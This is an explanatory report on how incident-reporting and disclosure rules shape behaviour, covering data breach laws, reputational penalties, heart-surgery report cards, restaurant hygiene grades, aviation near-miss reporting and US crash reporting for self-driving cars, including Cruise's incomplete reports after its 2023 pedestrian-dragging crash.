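State breach notification laws also differ in ways that could affect deterrence. Some require companies to tell a regulator as well as consumers. The laws also vary in whether victims or only officials can sue a company, and in how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone. Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that legal scholars have tended to treat all these laws as a way of informing consumers. He built a dataset of identity theft reports since 2000 to find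 out which kinds of law work.

These details matter because a letter alone gives people few ways to punish a company. Customers can leave, but people whose data is held by a credit bureau never chose to deal with it and have no business to withdraw. A regulator told of the breach can impose a fine. If the law lets a company decide that harm is unlikely, the company can avoid notifying anyone. Most French chemical plants similarly said they would assess an incident internally before deciding whether to report it.

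### Incidents that a company considers material

In July 2023, the SEC adopted a rule that required listed companies to report material data breaches in the same kind of filing as imminent-danger orders. A company had four business days to describe a cyber incident, counted from when it decided the incident was material rather than from the break-in. It had to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

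The rule took effect that December, and some companies soon reported incidents that they had not found to be material. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each reported that hackers linked to a foreign state had broken into staff email but had not materially affected its operations. Companies may have reported such incidents out of caution, since reporting too much does them little harm and they could face action from the SEC if they stay silent about a serious breach.

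In May 2024, the SEC official in charge of company filings asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors would not confuse them with material ones. A year later, several banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw the requirement, partly because they thought early publicity could help attackers.

A materiality test makes filings more informative because investors don't have to read about every minor incident. But it also judges incidents by their importance to investors. If a breach exposes a million strangers to fraud but the company expects no lawsuits or lost sales, the company may reasonably conclude that the breach isn't material. Section 1503 avoids this problem by requiring companies to report every serious citation, regardless of its effect on profits. Under a materiality test, Berkshire Hathaway could have left out its brick company's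 pit and probably its coal mines too.

### Whose injury costs a firm its reputation

Investors may sell shares because they expect the company to be fined or customers to trust it less. To separate the two, economists measure how much a company's market value falls when its misconduct becomes known, then subtract what it has to pay in fines and compensation. They treat the remainder as the reputational loss.

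News of misconduct often comes out over several years, through rumours, an investigation, a verdict and lawsuits. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studies a setting where most of it came out at once. Between 2001 and early 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) normally said nothing about an investigation until it had established misconduct and set the penalty. Investors in Britain also rarely sue companies over such misconduct, so the FSA's announcement usually gave the full legal cost.

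Armour and colleagues began with 341 announcements by the FSA and the London Stock Exchange, which regulates a market for smaller companies. They kept 40 after removing cases that involved individuals or unlisted firms, and cases where news had leaked or something else could have moved the share price that day.

In 26 of them, the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage investments or by delaying bad news. In the other 14, it had harmed people it did no business with. The Royal Bank of Scotland, for instance, paid £750,000 for breaking rules against money laundering. The figures below are average shares of the firm's market value.

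| | Wronged customers or investors | Wronged others |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62 percent | +0.24 percent |
| Fine | 0.13 percent | 0.19 percent |
| Compensation | 0.18 percent | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31 percent | None (a gain of 0.43 percent) |

On these averages, a firm worth £10 billion that cheated its customers would lose £262 million in market value. Fines and compensation would account for £31 million of that, and damage to its reputation for the other £231 million. A firm of the same size that helped criminals launder money would pay a fine of £19 million and lose nothing else.

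Across all 40 cases that Armour and colleagues studied, the average reputational loss was 1.41 percent of market value. This is about nine times the average fine, but only about five times fines and compensation together. They conclude that share prices fell by about nine times the amount of fines and compensation, but their figures support that multiple only for fines.

The finding that share prices don't fall when firms harm others is also uncertain, because it rests on 14 cases. The statistics Armour and colleagues report imply a 95 percent range for the average price change from a fall of about 1.9 percent to a rise of about 2.4 percent. The difference between wrongs to customers or investors and wrongs to others is more reliable, since it is statistically significant, but it shrinks from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points after adjusting for the firm's size, its industry, the payment it had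 to make and whether the case came after the 2007 financial crisis began. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had removed, for a total of 80, share prices fell by an average of 1.3 percent after wrongs to customers or investors and still did not fall after wrongs to others.

They also tested whether investors were reacting to the loss of a profitable but forbidden business. If so, investors should have reacted more strongly to misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as selling unsuitable products, than to misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential data. They found no such difference, although 26 cases is a small sample for this test.

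According to Armour and colleagues, most earlier studies had found the same split between customers and outsiders. Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) studied a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had. Armour and colleagues think this may be because the sample included less serious cases. Many safety incidents are also minor, so the 2.31 percent figure is probably too high for a typical one.

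### Pollution

Pollution mostly harms people who don't trade with the polluter. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that violators lost significant market value, but the loss was about as large as their legal penalties. Companies with larger penalties also lost more value, as expected if investors react mainly to the penalties themselves. Armour and colleagues found no relationship between the size of the penalty and the loss in value in the British cases.

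Karpoff and colleagues studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. They measured share price changes over two days around the first press report of each case and compared them with the fines, which they could document for 148 violations. This design is weaker than the British one because the first press report may appear years before the penalty, when investors can only guess how large it will be. If investors guess too low, the study will understate the reputational loss.

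In the newer data that Brady and colleagues added, share prices fell by less than before, possibly because legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them. The reputational penalty was also insignificant in these data.

Power companies may be especially well protected, because many households can't easily switch suppliers. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) found that violations had no effect on operating income and that consumers bore some of the financial burden. A company has little reason to take more care if it can add a penalty to its customers' bills.

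BP's oil spill shows that harm to outsiders can sometimes reduce a company's sales. Most drivers who avoided BP's filling stations in 2010 had not suffered from the spill themselves. But the spill was one of the best-known industrial disasters in decades, and drivers could usually find another brand nearby. The typical violation in Karpoff and colleagues' sample would have attracted much less attention, and many polluters sell nothing directly to the public.

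A company can also repair its reputation without helping the people it harmed. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues found that after serious misconduct comes to light, such as an oil spill or a major labour lawsuit, firms take more steps to improve their image, but these typically don't benefit the victims. The steps appear to be aimed at consumers, whatever the firm did wrong. Share prices rose in response to these steps, yet firms that took more of them later had smaller reductions in penalties for the same kind of violation.

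### Larger fines for harm to outsiders

If a company's reputation doesn't suffer when it harms outsiders, fines have to be larger. Wehrly, in *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, sets out the usual economic theory, in which the expected penalty for an offence, including any damage to reputation, should equal the harm it does to society. Suppose that a leak does £100 million of damage and that regulators catch half of all offenders. Those who are caught should then lose £200 million each. If customers and investors would take away £150 million of business, a fine of £50 million is enough, but if they would take away nothing, the fine has to be the full £200 million.

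The British fines were far too small to make up such a difference. On average, firms that harmed outsiders paid fines worth 0.19 percent of their market value, compared with 0.13 percent for firms that wronged customers or investors. But the firms that harmed outsiders paid no compensation, so they paid less in total. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues argue that penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders. They add that regulators seem to have recognised this, since banks later paid far larger sums for manipulating interest rates and currency markets.

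By contrast, Brady and colleagues found that US environmental penalties fell, at least relative to the value of the companies. Publishing more violations is unlikely to make up for the decline. If investors react mainly to the expected fine, they have little reason to sell on news of a violation that carries a small one.

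## Surgeon report cards, restaurant grades and aviation near misses

A surgeon can often choose which patients appear in her results, whereas a mining company can't choose which of its serious citations appear in its financial reports. If the state publishes her patients' death rate, the surgeon can lower it by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

### Published death rates for heart surgery

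In a coronary bypass operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery in the heart. In December 1990, New York State began publishing the share of bypass patients who died at each hospital, and in 1992 it added death rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Researchers call these publications report cards.

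Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not automatically look bad. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might avoid very ill patients anyway. A surgeon knows things about a patient that the state's database leaves out, such as how complicated his diabetes is, so she can pick people who are healthier than the data suggest. A mediocre surgeon can also get results similar to a good surgeon's by treating mostly healthy patients, who tend to do well with anybody. And because the figures are often based on few operations, a cautious surgeon may not want to risk the publicity from two or three unlucky deaths, even if the adjustment is right on average.

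In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Fifty-nine percent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Dranove and colleagues used 1987–1994 records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They looked at about 970,000 people who had a bypass and about 1.8 million who went to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can decline bypass patients because the operation is usually scheduled in advance, but hospitals have little say over who arrives with a heart attack. If the patients getting bypasses were healthier after the report cards were introduced, but those arriving with heart attacks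 were not, surgeons were probably choosing their patients.

Dranove and colleagues judged how ill people were from what their hospital care had cost in the year before they were admitted.

| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0 percent |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1 percent |
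| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5 percent |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4 percent |

After allowing for differences between hospitals, they estimate that the report cards made bypass patients about 4 to 5 percent healthier by this measure. They found no such change among heart attack patients.

### What happened to sicker patients

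Among heart attack patients, the share who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13 percent. All of the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, meaning those who had been, the rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, from 8.8 percent. Both groups became less likely to have either procedure within a day of arriving at the hospital.

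The sicker patients then did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.1 percentage points; the average for all heart attack patients was 9.4 percent. Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points. Deaths rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not clearly change in another. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Average hospital spending rose by about 4 percent. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

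The 2.1-point rise in heart failure is surprisingly large. Even if every sicker patient who missed an angioplasty had later come back with heart failure, that would explain at most 1.7 points. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and a more general caution caused the rest of the rise. But only two states had these report cards, and anything else that changed in their hospitals at the same time would look like an effect of publication.

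When Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbours Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, they found that heart failure among sicker patients rose by about 1.5 points, while bypasses and angioplasties together fell by about 3. These estimates are easier to believe, although they still require about half of the missed procedures to have led to a readmission. The shift towards healthier patients is better established than the amount of harm it did.

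The report cards also seem to have helped some patients find a suitable hospital. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues assume are better on average, began treating sicker heart attack patients. The severity of their patients' illness rose by about 15 percent relative to that at other hospitals. This was probably an improvement, because very ill people have the most to gain from a good hospital.

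### Why other studies found better care

Earlier studies had concluded that New York's report card improved care. Peterson and colleagues (1998) estimated that it lowered the share of bypass patients who died within 30 days by 0.7 percentage points. Using the same method, Dranove and colleagues got a similar result, a fall of about 1 percentage point in the share who died within a year. But they think this share fell mainly because surgeons were operating on healthier people.

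The published death rate can fall while more people die. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. For 800 of them the risk of dying is 2 percent, and for the other 200, who have complications that the state's database doesn't record, it is 10 percent. If surgeons operate on everybody, 36 people die and the published rate is 3.6 percent.

If surgeons turn away 150 of the complicated cases, 21 of the remaining 850 patients die and the published death rate falls by nearly a third, to 2.5 percent. If 16 percent of the patients they turned away die without the operation, that adds 24 deaths. The total is then 45, a quarter more than before.

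Surgeons may have improved their care as well as become more selective about patients. Dranove and colleagues cite research in which poorly rated hospitals changed how they cared for patients, and highly rated hospitals and doctors attracted more patients. Chen and Meinecke (2012) also found both patient selection and better care when report cards were public, according to the Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012).

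The two sets of findings also cover different people. Heart attack patients accounted for only about a quarter of bypass operations on older Americans in 1994. The other patients may have benefited from better surgery, but Dranove and colleagues' figures on heart failure would not show it. Their data also cover at most four years of publication, so they would miss slower improvements that might come from weak surgeons giving up bypass surgery and others investing in training.

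### Leaving cases out of the count

Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everybody with an illness, rather than for everybody who has an operation. A hospital that declined to operate on a heart attack patient would still have to count him. In California and Wisconsin, which already reported deaths by illness, they found no robust sign of selection, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. This is only slight evidence for the idea, since California's report card took effect in the last year of the data.

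Companies can leave cases out of the count by exploiting a definition. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, review reporting rules in nine US industries and give an example from data breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, because a thief can't read it without the key. Kesari found that companies also left breaches unreported when the thief had taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

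Kesari also found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average. Wei and Heim think this may be because the laws deterred careless practices.

Vague definitions make it even easier for companies to avoid reporting problems. Wei and Heim describe how the US road safety regulator failed to make clear which documents about safety defects it wanted from car manufacturers. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the defects were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

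### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles seemed to offer much better evidence in favor of publication, because researchers found an improvement there in a measure that neither restaurants nor their inspectors recorded.

In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection grades in the window. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make the display compulsory, and by the end of 1998 most restaurants were in cities that had done so.

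*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. It also found that customers responded to the grades. Before they were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B.

Scores could have gone up because inspectors became more generous, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions across California for illnesses that people usually catch from food. After the grades appeared, these admissions fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

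This finding greatly influenced policy. In the years that followed, nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading, including New York City, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the adoption debates the paper identified.

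Ho and colleagues had believed it too. They planned to use hospital admissions to measure the results of a grading trial in and around Seattle, but calculated that admissions vary so much by chance that the trial would probably fail to detect even a 20 percent fall. They then re-examined the Los Angeles case to find out why the effect had been so easy to see there.

### An outbreak from contaminated eggs

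Jin and Leslie used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained hospital admissions data from 1983 to 2009 and the state's reports of salmonella cases back to 1964. The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California shortly before restaurant grading began.

The main cause seems to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with stricter safety measures, such as testing and vaccination, and cases fell across Southern California. Northern California had no such outbreak. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, and only from 1995, so they mistook the end of the outbreak for an effect of the grades.

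Neighbouring Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times, but its salmonella rate followed almost the same path.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced grades, cases fell by 20 percent there and by 41 percent in Orange County.

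Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which checks whether a method wrongly finds an effect in places where the policy did not change. They repeated Jin and Leslie's analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998, and estimated that admissions fell by 24 to 27 percent, the same range as for Los Angeles.

The original equation also had a mistake. Jin and Leslie wanted to compare food poisoning with digestive disorders that restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect, such as ulcers. But their equation gave both kinds of illness the same trend outside Los Angeles, where food poisoning was falling and the other disorders were rising.

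The effect of the error is clearest when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. After the grades were introduced, food poisoning admissions fell by about 17 percent in both places, and other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 percent in both, so the grades appear to have made no difference. The faulty equation uses a single fall of about 5 percent for both kinds of admission in the rest of Southern California. Los Angeles then seems to have had an unusually large drop in food poisoning and an unusually large rise in other disorders, and the equation produces an estimate that the grades caused a 24 percent reduction.

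Correcting the equation still leaves a fall of 14 to 18 percent compared with the rest of California. The fall shrinks to about 10 percent and is no longer statistically significant when Ho and colleagues add campylobacter, a very common food-borne infection that Jin and Leslie had left out.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They found that admissions in Los Angeles still fell markedly relative to central and Northern California, though not relative to the rest of Southern California. They wrote that this might be because the Los Angeles grades improved hygiene in nearby counties too.

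Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the new analysis still began in 1995 and so missed the peak of the outbreak. When they added two earlier years of data, they found no evidence of an effect. The spillover explanation is also hard to believe for Orange County, because it requires the grades to have worked twice as well there in 1998 as they did in Los Angeles.

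These results don't rule out a modest improvement in health from the grades. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better methods can't reliably detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. Their corrected estimate for compulsory grades, with Southern California as the comparison, is zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 18 percent to a rise of 22 percent.

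### Whether the kitchens became cleaner

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's findings about inspection scores and revenue. Customers may well have preferred restaurants with an A, and restaurants had a reason to want one. But without the fall in illness, it is hard to tell whether scores rose because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors graded more leniently.

The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that restaurant inspectors have become more lenient over time, and describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. An inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may find it awkward to give one.

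A later experiment on the review website Yelp has a similar weakness. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, a conference paper, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to earn a second one. The owners may have cleaned up, but inspectors still assign the scores that trigger warnings, so more lenient scoring could also explain the result.

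As with mine citations, information that people could already find had more effect once it appeared where they were making a decision.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Dirty restaurant kitchens and deaths after bypass surgery are hard to hide completely, because people other than the owner or surgeon see them. But a pilot who drifts from her assigned altitude for a few seconds may be the only person who knows. If she reports it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, she risks a penalty she could have avoided by saying nothing.

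The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975, is meant to remove that risk. The pilot sends her account to NASA, which can't punish airlines or their crews. NASA removes the details that would identify her. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the report in an enforcement case. NASA studies the reports and regularly issues feedback on the hazards they describe, so other crews can learn from her mistake.

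Wei and Heim attribute the system's success partly to these protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. They add that an agency that isn't a regulator may be more willing to ask for reports. A regulator may worry that a long list of near misses will make it look as if it has failed.

The system is valuable because most incidents do little or no harm, and a regulator that heard only about disasters would miss nearly all of them. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and 82 percent caused none.

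By 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim say the system has turned up information that no other source had. But a count of self-reported incidents can't show that flying became safer, since it could rise simply because crews trust NASA more. Even a useful lesson prevents an accident only if airlines act on it. Accident rates alone can't show whether confidential reporting helped either, because aviation has changed in too many other ways since 1975.

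Confidentiality does not guarantee reports either. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. That suggests legal protection matters, though people don't always do what they say in surveys.

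Aviation collects confidential reports, but airlines must also report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates major accidents and publishes its findings, including the names of the companies involved. Like NASA, the board can't fine anybody, and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to take part in its investigations. They also note that few reporting systems both hold people responsible and help others learn, because fear of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Aviation avoids this problem by running several systems side by side.

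### Who else could have found out

Publishing names works best for events that other people can verify. A company or surgeon gains little by staying silent about a plane crash or a patient's death, so publishing names discourages few reports. Customers, workers and regulators can then respond to the public record. The bypass report cards show that the people named must also have little control over which cases get counted.

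When only those involved know what happened, a rule that publishes names will mostly expose those who report honestly. As Etienne points out, regulators depend almost completely on companies to learn of events with no visible effects. Some British companies told their regulator they were afraid of losing contracts if they reported everything the law required. Promising not to name companies removes that particular fear.

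When reports are confidential, customers and workers can't punish a company for incidents they never hear about, so any improvement depends on whoever receives the report. BP's Texas City refinery had eight similar incidents before its 2005 explosion. Staff had failed to report three of them, and only two had led to an investigation. Better reporting would have helped with the missing reports but not with the lack of investigations.

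Lenient treatment also tends to attract reports of minor violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Etienne cites studies showing that most of the violations companies reported were small, and that they seemed to report them to win the agency's trust and get inspectors "off their back". The reported violations were small partly because the scheme excludes more serious events.

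A regulator can protect a confidential report and still investigate and publish the event if an inspector or witness discovers it independently. This keeps some of the pressure of publicity. Without this rule, a company could report an accident confidentially just to keep it quiet. Alarms and automatic logs also reduce the number of events that only one person knows about. But if only the company can read the logs, the regulator still has to rely on it to report what they contain.

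## Crash reporting by self-driving car companies

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report even some minor collisions to a regulator, which publishes the reports and names the company. Pilots there, by contrast, can report small mistakes in confidence.

### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a human to keep watching the road. The robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, use automated driving systems. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order named 106 companies in May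 2026, and the agency expected about 9,100 new crash reports a year.

A company must report a crash if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't avoid a report by having the system hand over control at the last moment. The deadlines below come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Deadline | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
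|---|---|---|
| Five days | Somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing | The same, except towing |
| 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, and cheaper ones if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | None |

A company's duty to report a crash begins when it hears of the crash from any source, including a newspaper, even if it hasn't checked the story. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

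NHTSA posts the reports on its website every month, where anyone can download the company's name, the car model, and the month and circumstances of the crash. Companies may ask to withhold three things as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Consumer Reports objected in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that researchers and the public need the written account to understand how a crash occurred.

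In September 2026, four test versions of Tesla's Cybercab crashed with a human driver at the wheel, and two of the crashes injured somebody. Tesla withheld the written account of all four, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI and then edited. As a result, the public can learn that one Cybercab was going 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway before it collided with another car, but not which car was at fault.

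Early in 2025, some people expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. NHTSA kept it but reduced the work involved by dropping the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes and the requirement that companies file every month even if they had nothing to report. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version did little about companies that fail to report crashes. The amended order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

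In May 2026 NHTSA also declined to add near misses to its reporting order, because reporting them would be more work for companies. As a result, some dangerous conduct never enters the data. For example, a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed under the order's definition. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July the agency warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances.

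### What Cruise left out

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Luu, a programmer who published detailed notes on the later investigation, writes that the car could have driven up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a broken sensor.

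Shortly before 1 a.m., Cruise issued a statement that correctly blamed the other driver but did not mention the dragging. Employees later said they had not yet known about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in the company's chat that the car had moved after the collision, and at 6 a.m. more than 100 people joined a meeting where this was discussed. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his head of communications then considered changing the statement but decided not to.

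Later that morning, Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. They told investigators they had played a 45-second video showing the dragging. But the internet connection was poor, and nobody from Cruise described what the video showed. In the afternoon they played it without trouble to the city's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise also uploaded the video to NHTSA, and an hour later sent the agency a written report that left out the dragging.

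Forbes first reported the story on 6 October. Five days later, Cruise sent NHTSA a second report that also left out the dragging, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed it to add that detail. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

Staying silent about the dragging made little strategic sense for Cruise, because the victim, the firefighters who freed her and several city officials all had reason to know about it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that Cruise's managers were fixated on correcting news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Bad publicity, and the fear of more, seems to have made Cruise less open with its regulators.

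Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. It did not interview the regulators and could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) also points out that Quinn Emanuel was working for both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

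Ten months later, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding.

### What the crash cost and what the silence cost

| Consequence | Date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety investigation | October 2023 | The crash and three other events involving pedestrians |
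| Loss of driverless permit | October 2023 | Both |
| Recall of 950 driving systems | November 2023 | The crash |
| $1.5 million fine from NHTSA | September 2024 | Incomplete reports |
| $500,000 criminal fine | November 2024 | A false report |
| End of the robotaxi business | December 2024 | Unclear |

The suspension of Cruise's permit mattered far more than the fines. The DMV said it suspended the permit because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Its response to earlier collisions gives some idea of how it would have treated the crash alone. In August 2023, after several collisions, including one with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet but let the company keep operating. The October crash was worse, so a harsher response was likely even without the misrepresentation. Still, Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound",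 and if Cruise had not stayed silent, the DMV would probably have restricted its operations instead of shutting them down.

Cruise then took its cars off the road across the country. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. GM might have given up on such an expensive project even if Cruise had been candid. But Cruise never restarted its driverless service after the suspension, while Waymo expanded that year.

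The federal fines for concealment totaled $2 million. A company hoping to dominate a new industry could easily risk a fine of that size, but not the loss of its permit. This fits Han and colleagues' model of a technology race, in which a penalty deters a developer only if it threatens the prize for winning.

### Crashes per mile

A ranking of companies by the number of crashes in NHTSA's files is mostly a ranking by size. The agency doesn't collect mileage, and it warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that it has not adjusted the counts for miles driven or the number of cars.

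Dividing crash counts by miles driven doesn't make companies fully comparable, because they also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. A robotaxi has cameras and sensors and sends data to its operator. An ordinary car with driver assistance belongs to a private owner, and its manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner complains.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
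| Miles driven | 1 million | 20 million |
| Actual crashes | 10 | 60 |
| Share the company hears about | 40 percent | 100 percent |
| Reported crashes | 4 | 60 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 4 | 3 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 10 | 3 |

Company A's cars crash more than three times as often as Company B's. But B looks 15 times as dangerous by the raw count of reported crashes, and A looks only slightly worse by reported crashes per mile.

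The order gives companies little reason to close this gap. They must report what they hear but don't have to look for further details. A manufacturer that installed better crash detection would therefore publish more crashes than a competitor that didn't. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies left out, but these sources are also likely to miss minor ones.

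Changes in even one company's count are hard to interpret. Tesla's robotaxi reports rose from 22 in July 2026 to 43 that autumn, according to AutoGuide. Its cars may have become more dangerous, or Tesla may have put more of them on the road. The median speed before these crashes was 1 mph, so many of them are weak evidence of how the cars would behave in fast traffic. Under the 2025 amendment, companies no longer report a crash in which another vehicle hits their car and does less than $1,000 of damage, unless the crash meets one of the more serious criteria. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from this change alone.

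### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo publishes the mileage that NHTSA doesn't collect and compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates. In 2025, Kusano and other Waymo researchers published an analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (confidence interval 39 to 99 percent).

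Waymo has an interest in these results. Outsiders can check its crashes against NHTSA's files, but they mostly have to trust Waymo on mileage. The human crash rate is also an estimate, which Waymo's researchers adjusted upwards because police never record roughly a third of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the 92 percent reduction would be about 88 percent, so the adjustment doesn't explain the result. The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with, since the average includes people who are drunk or driving old cars.

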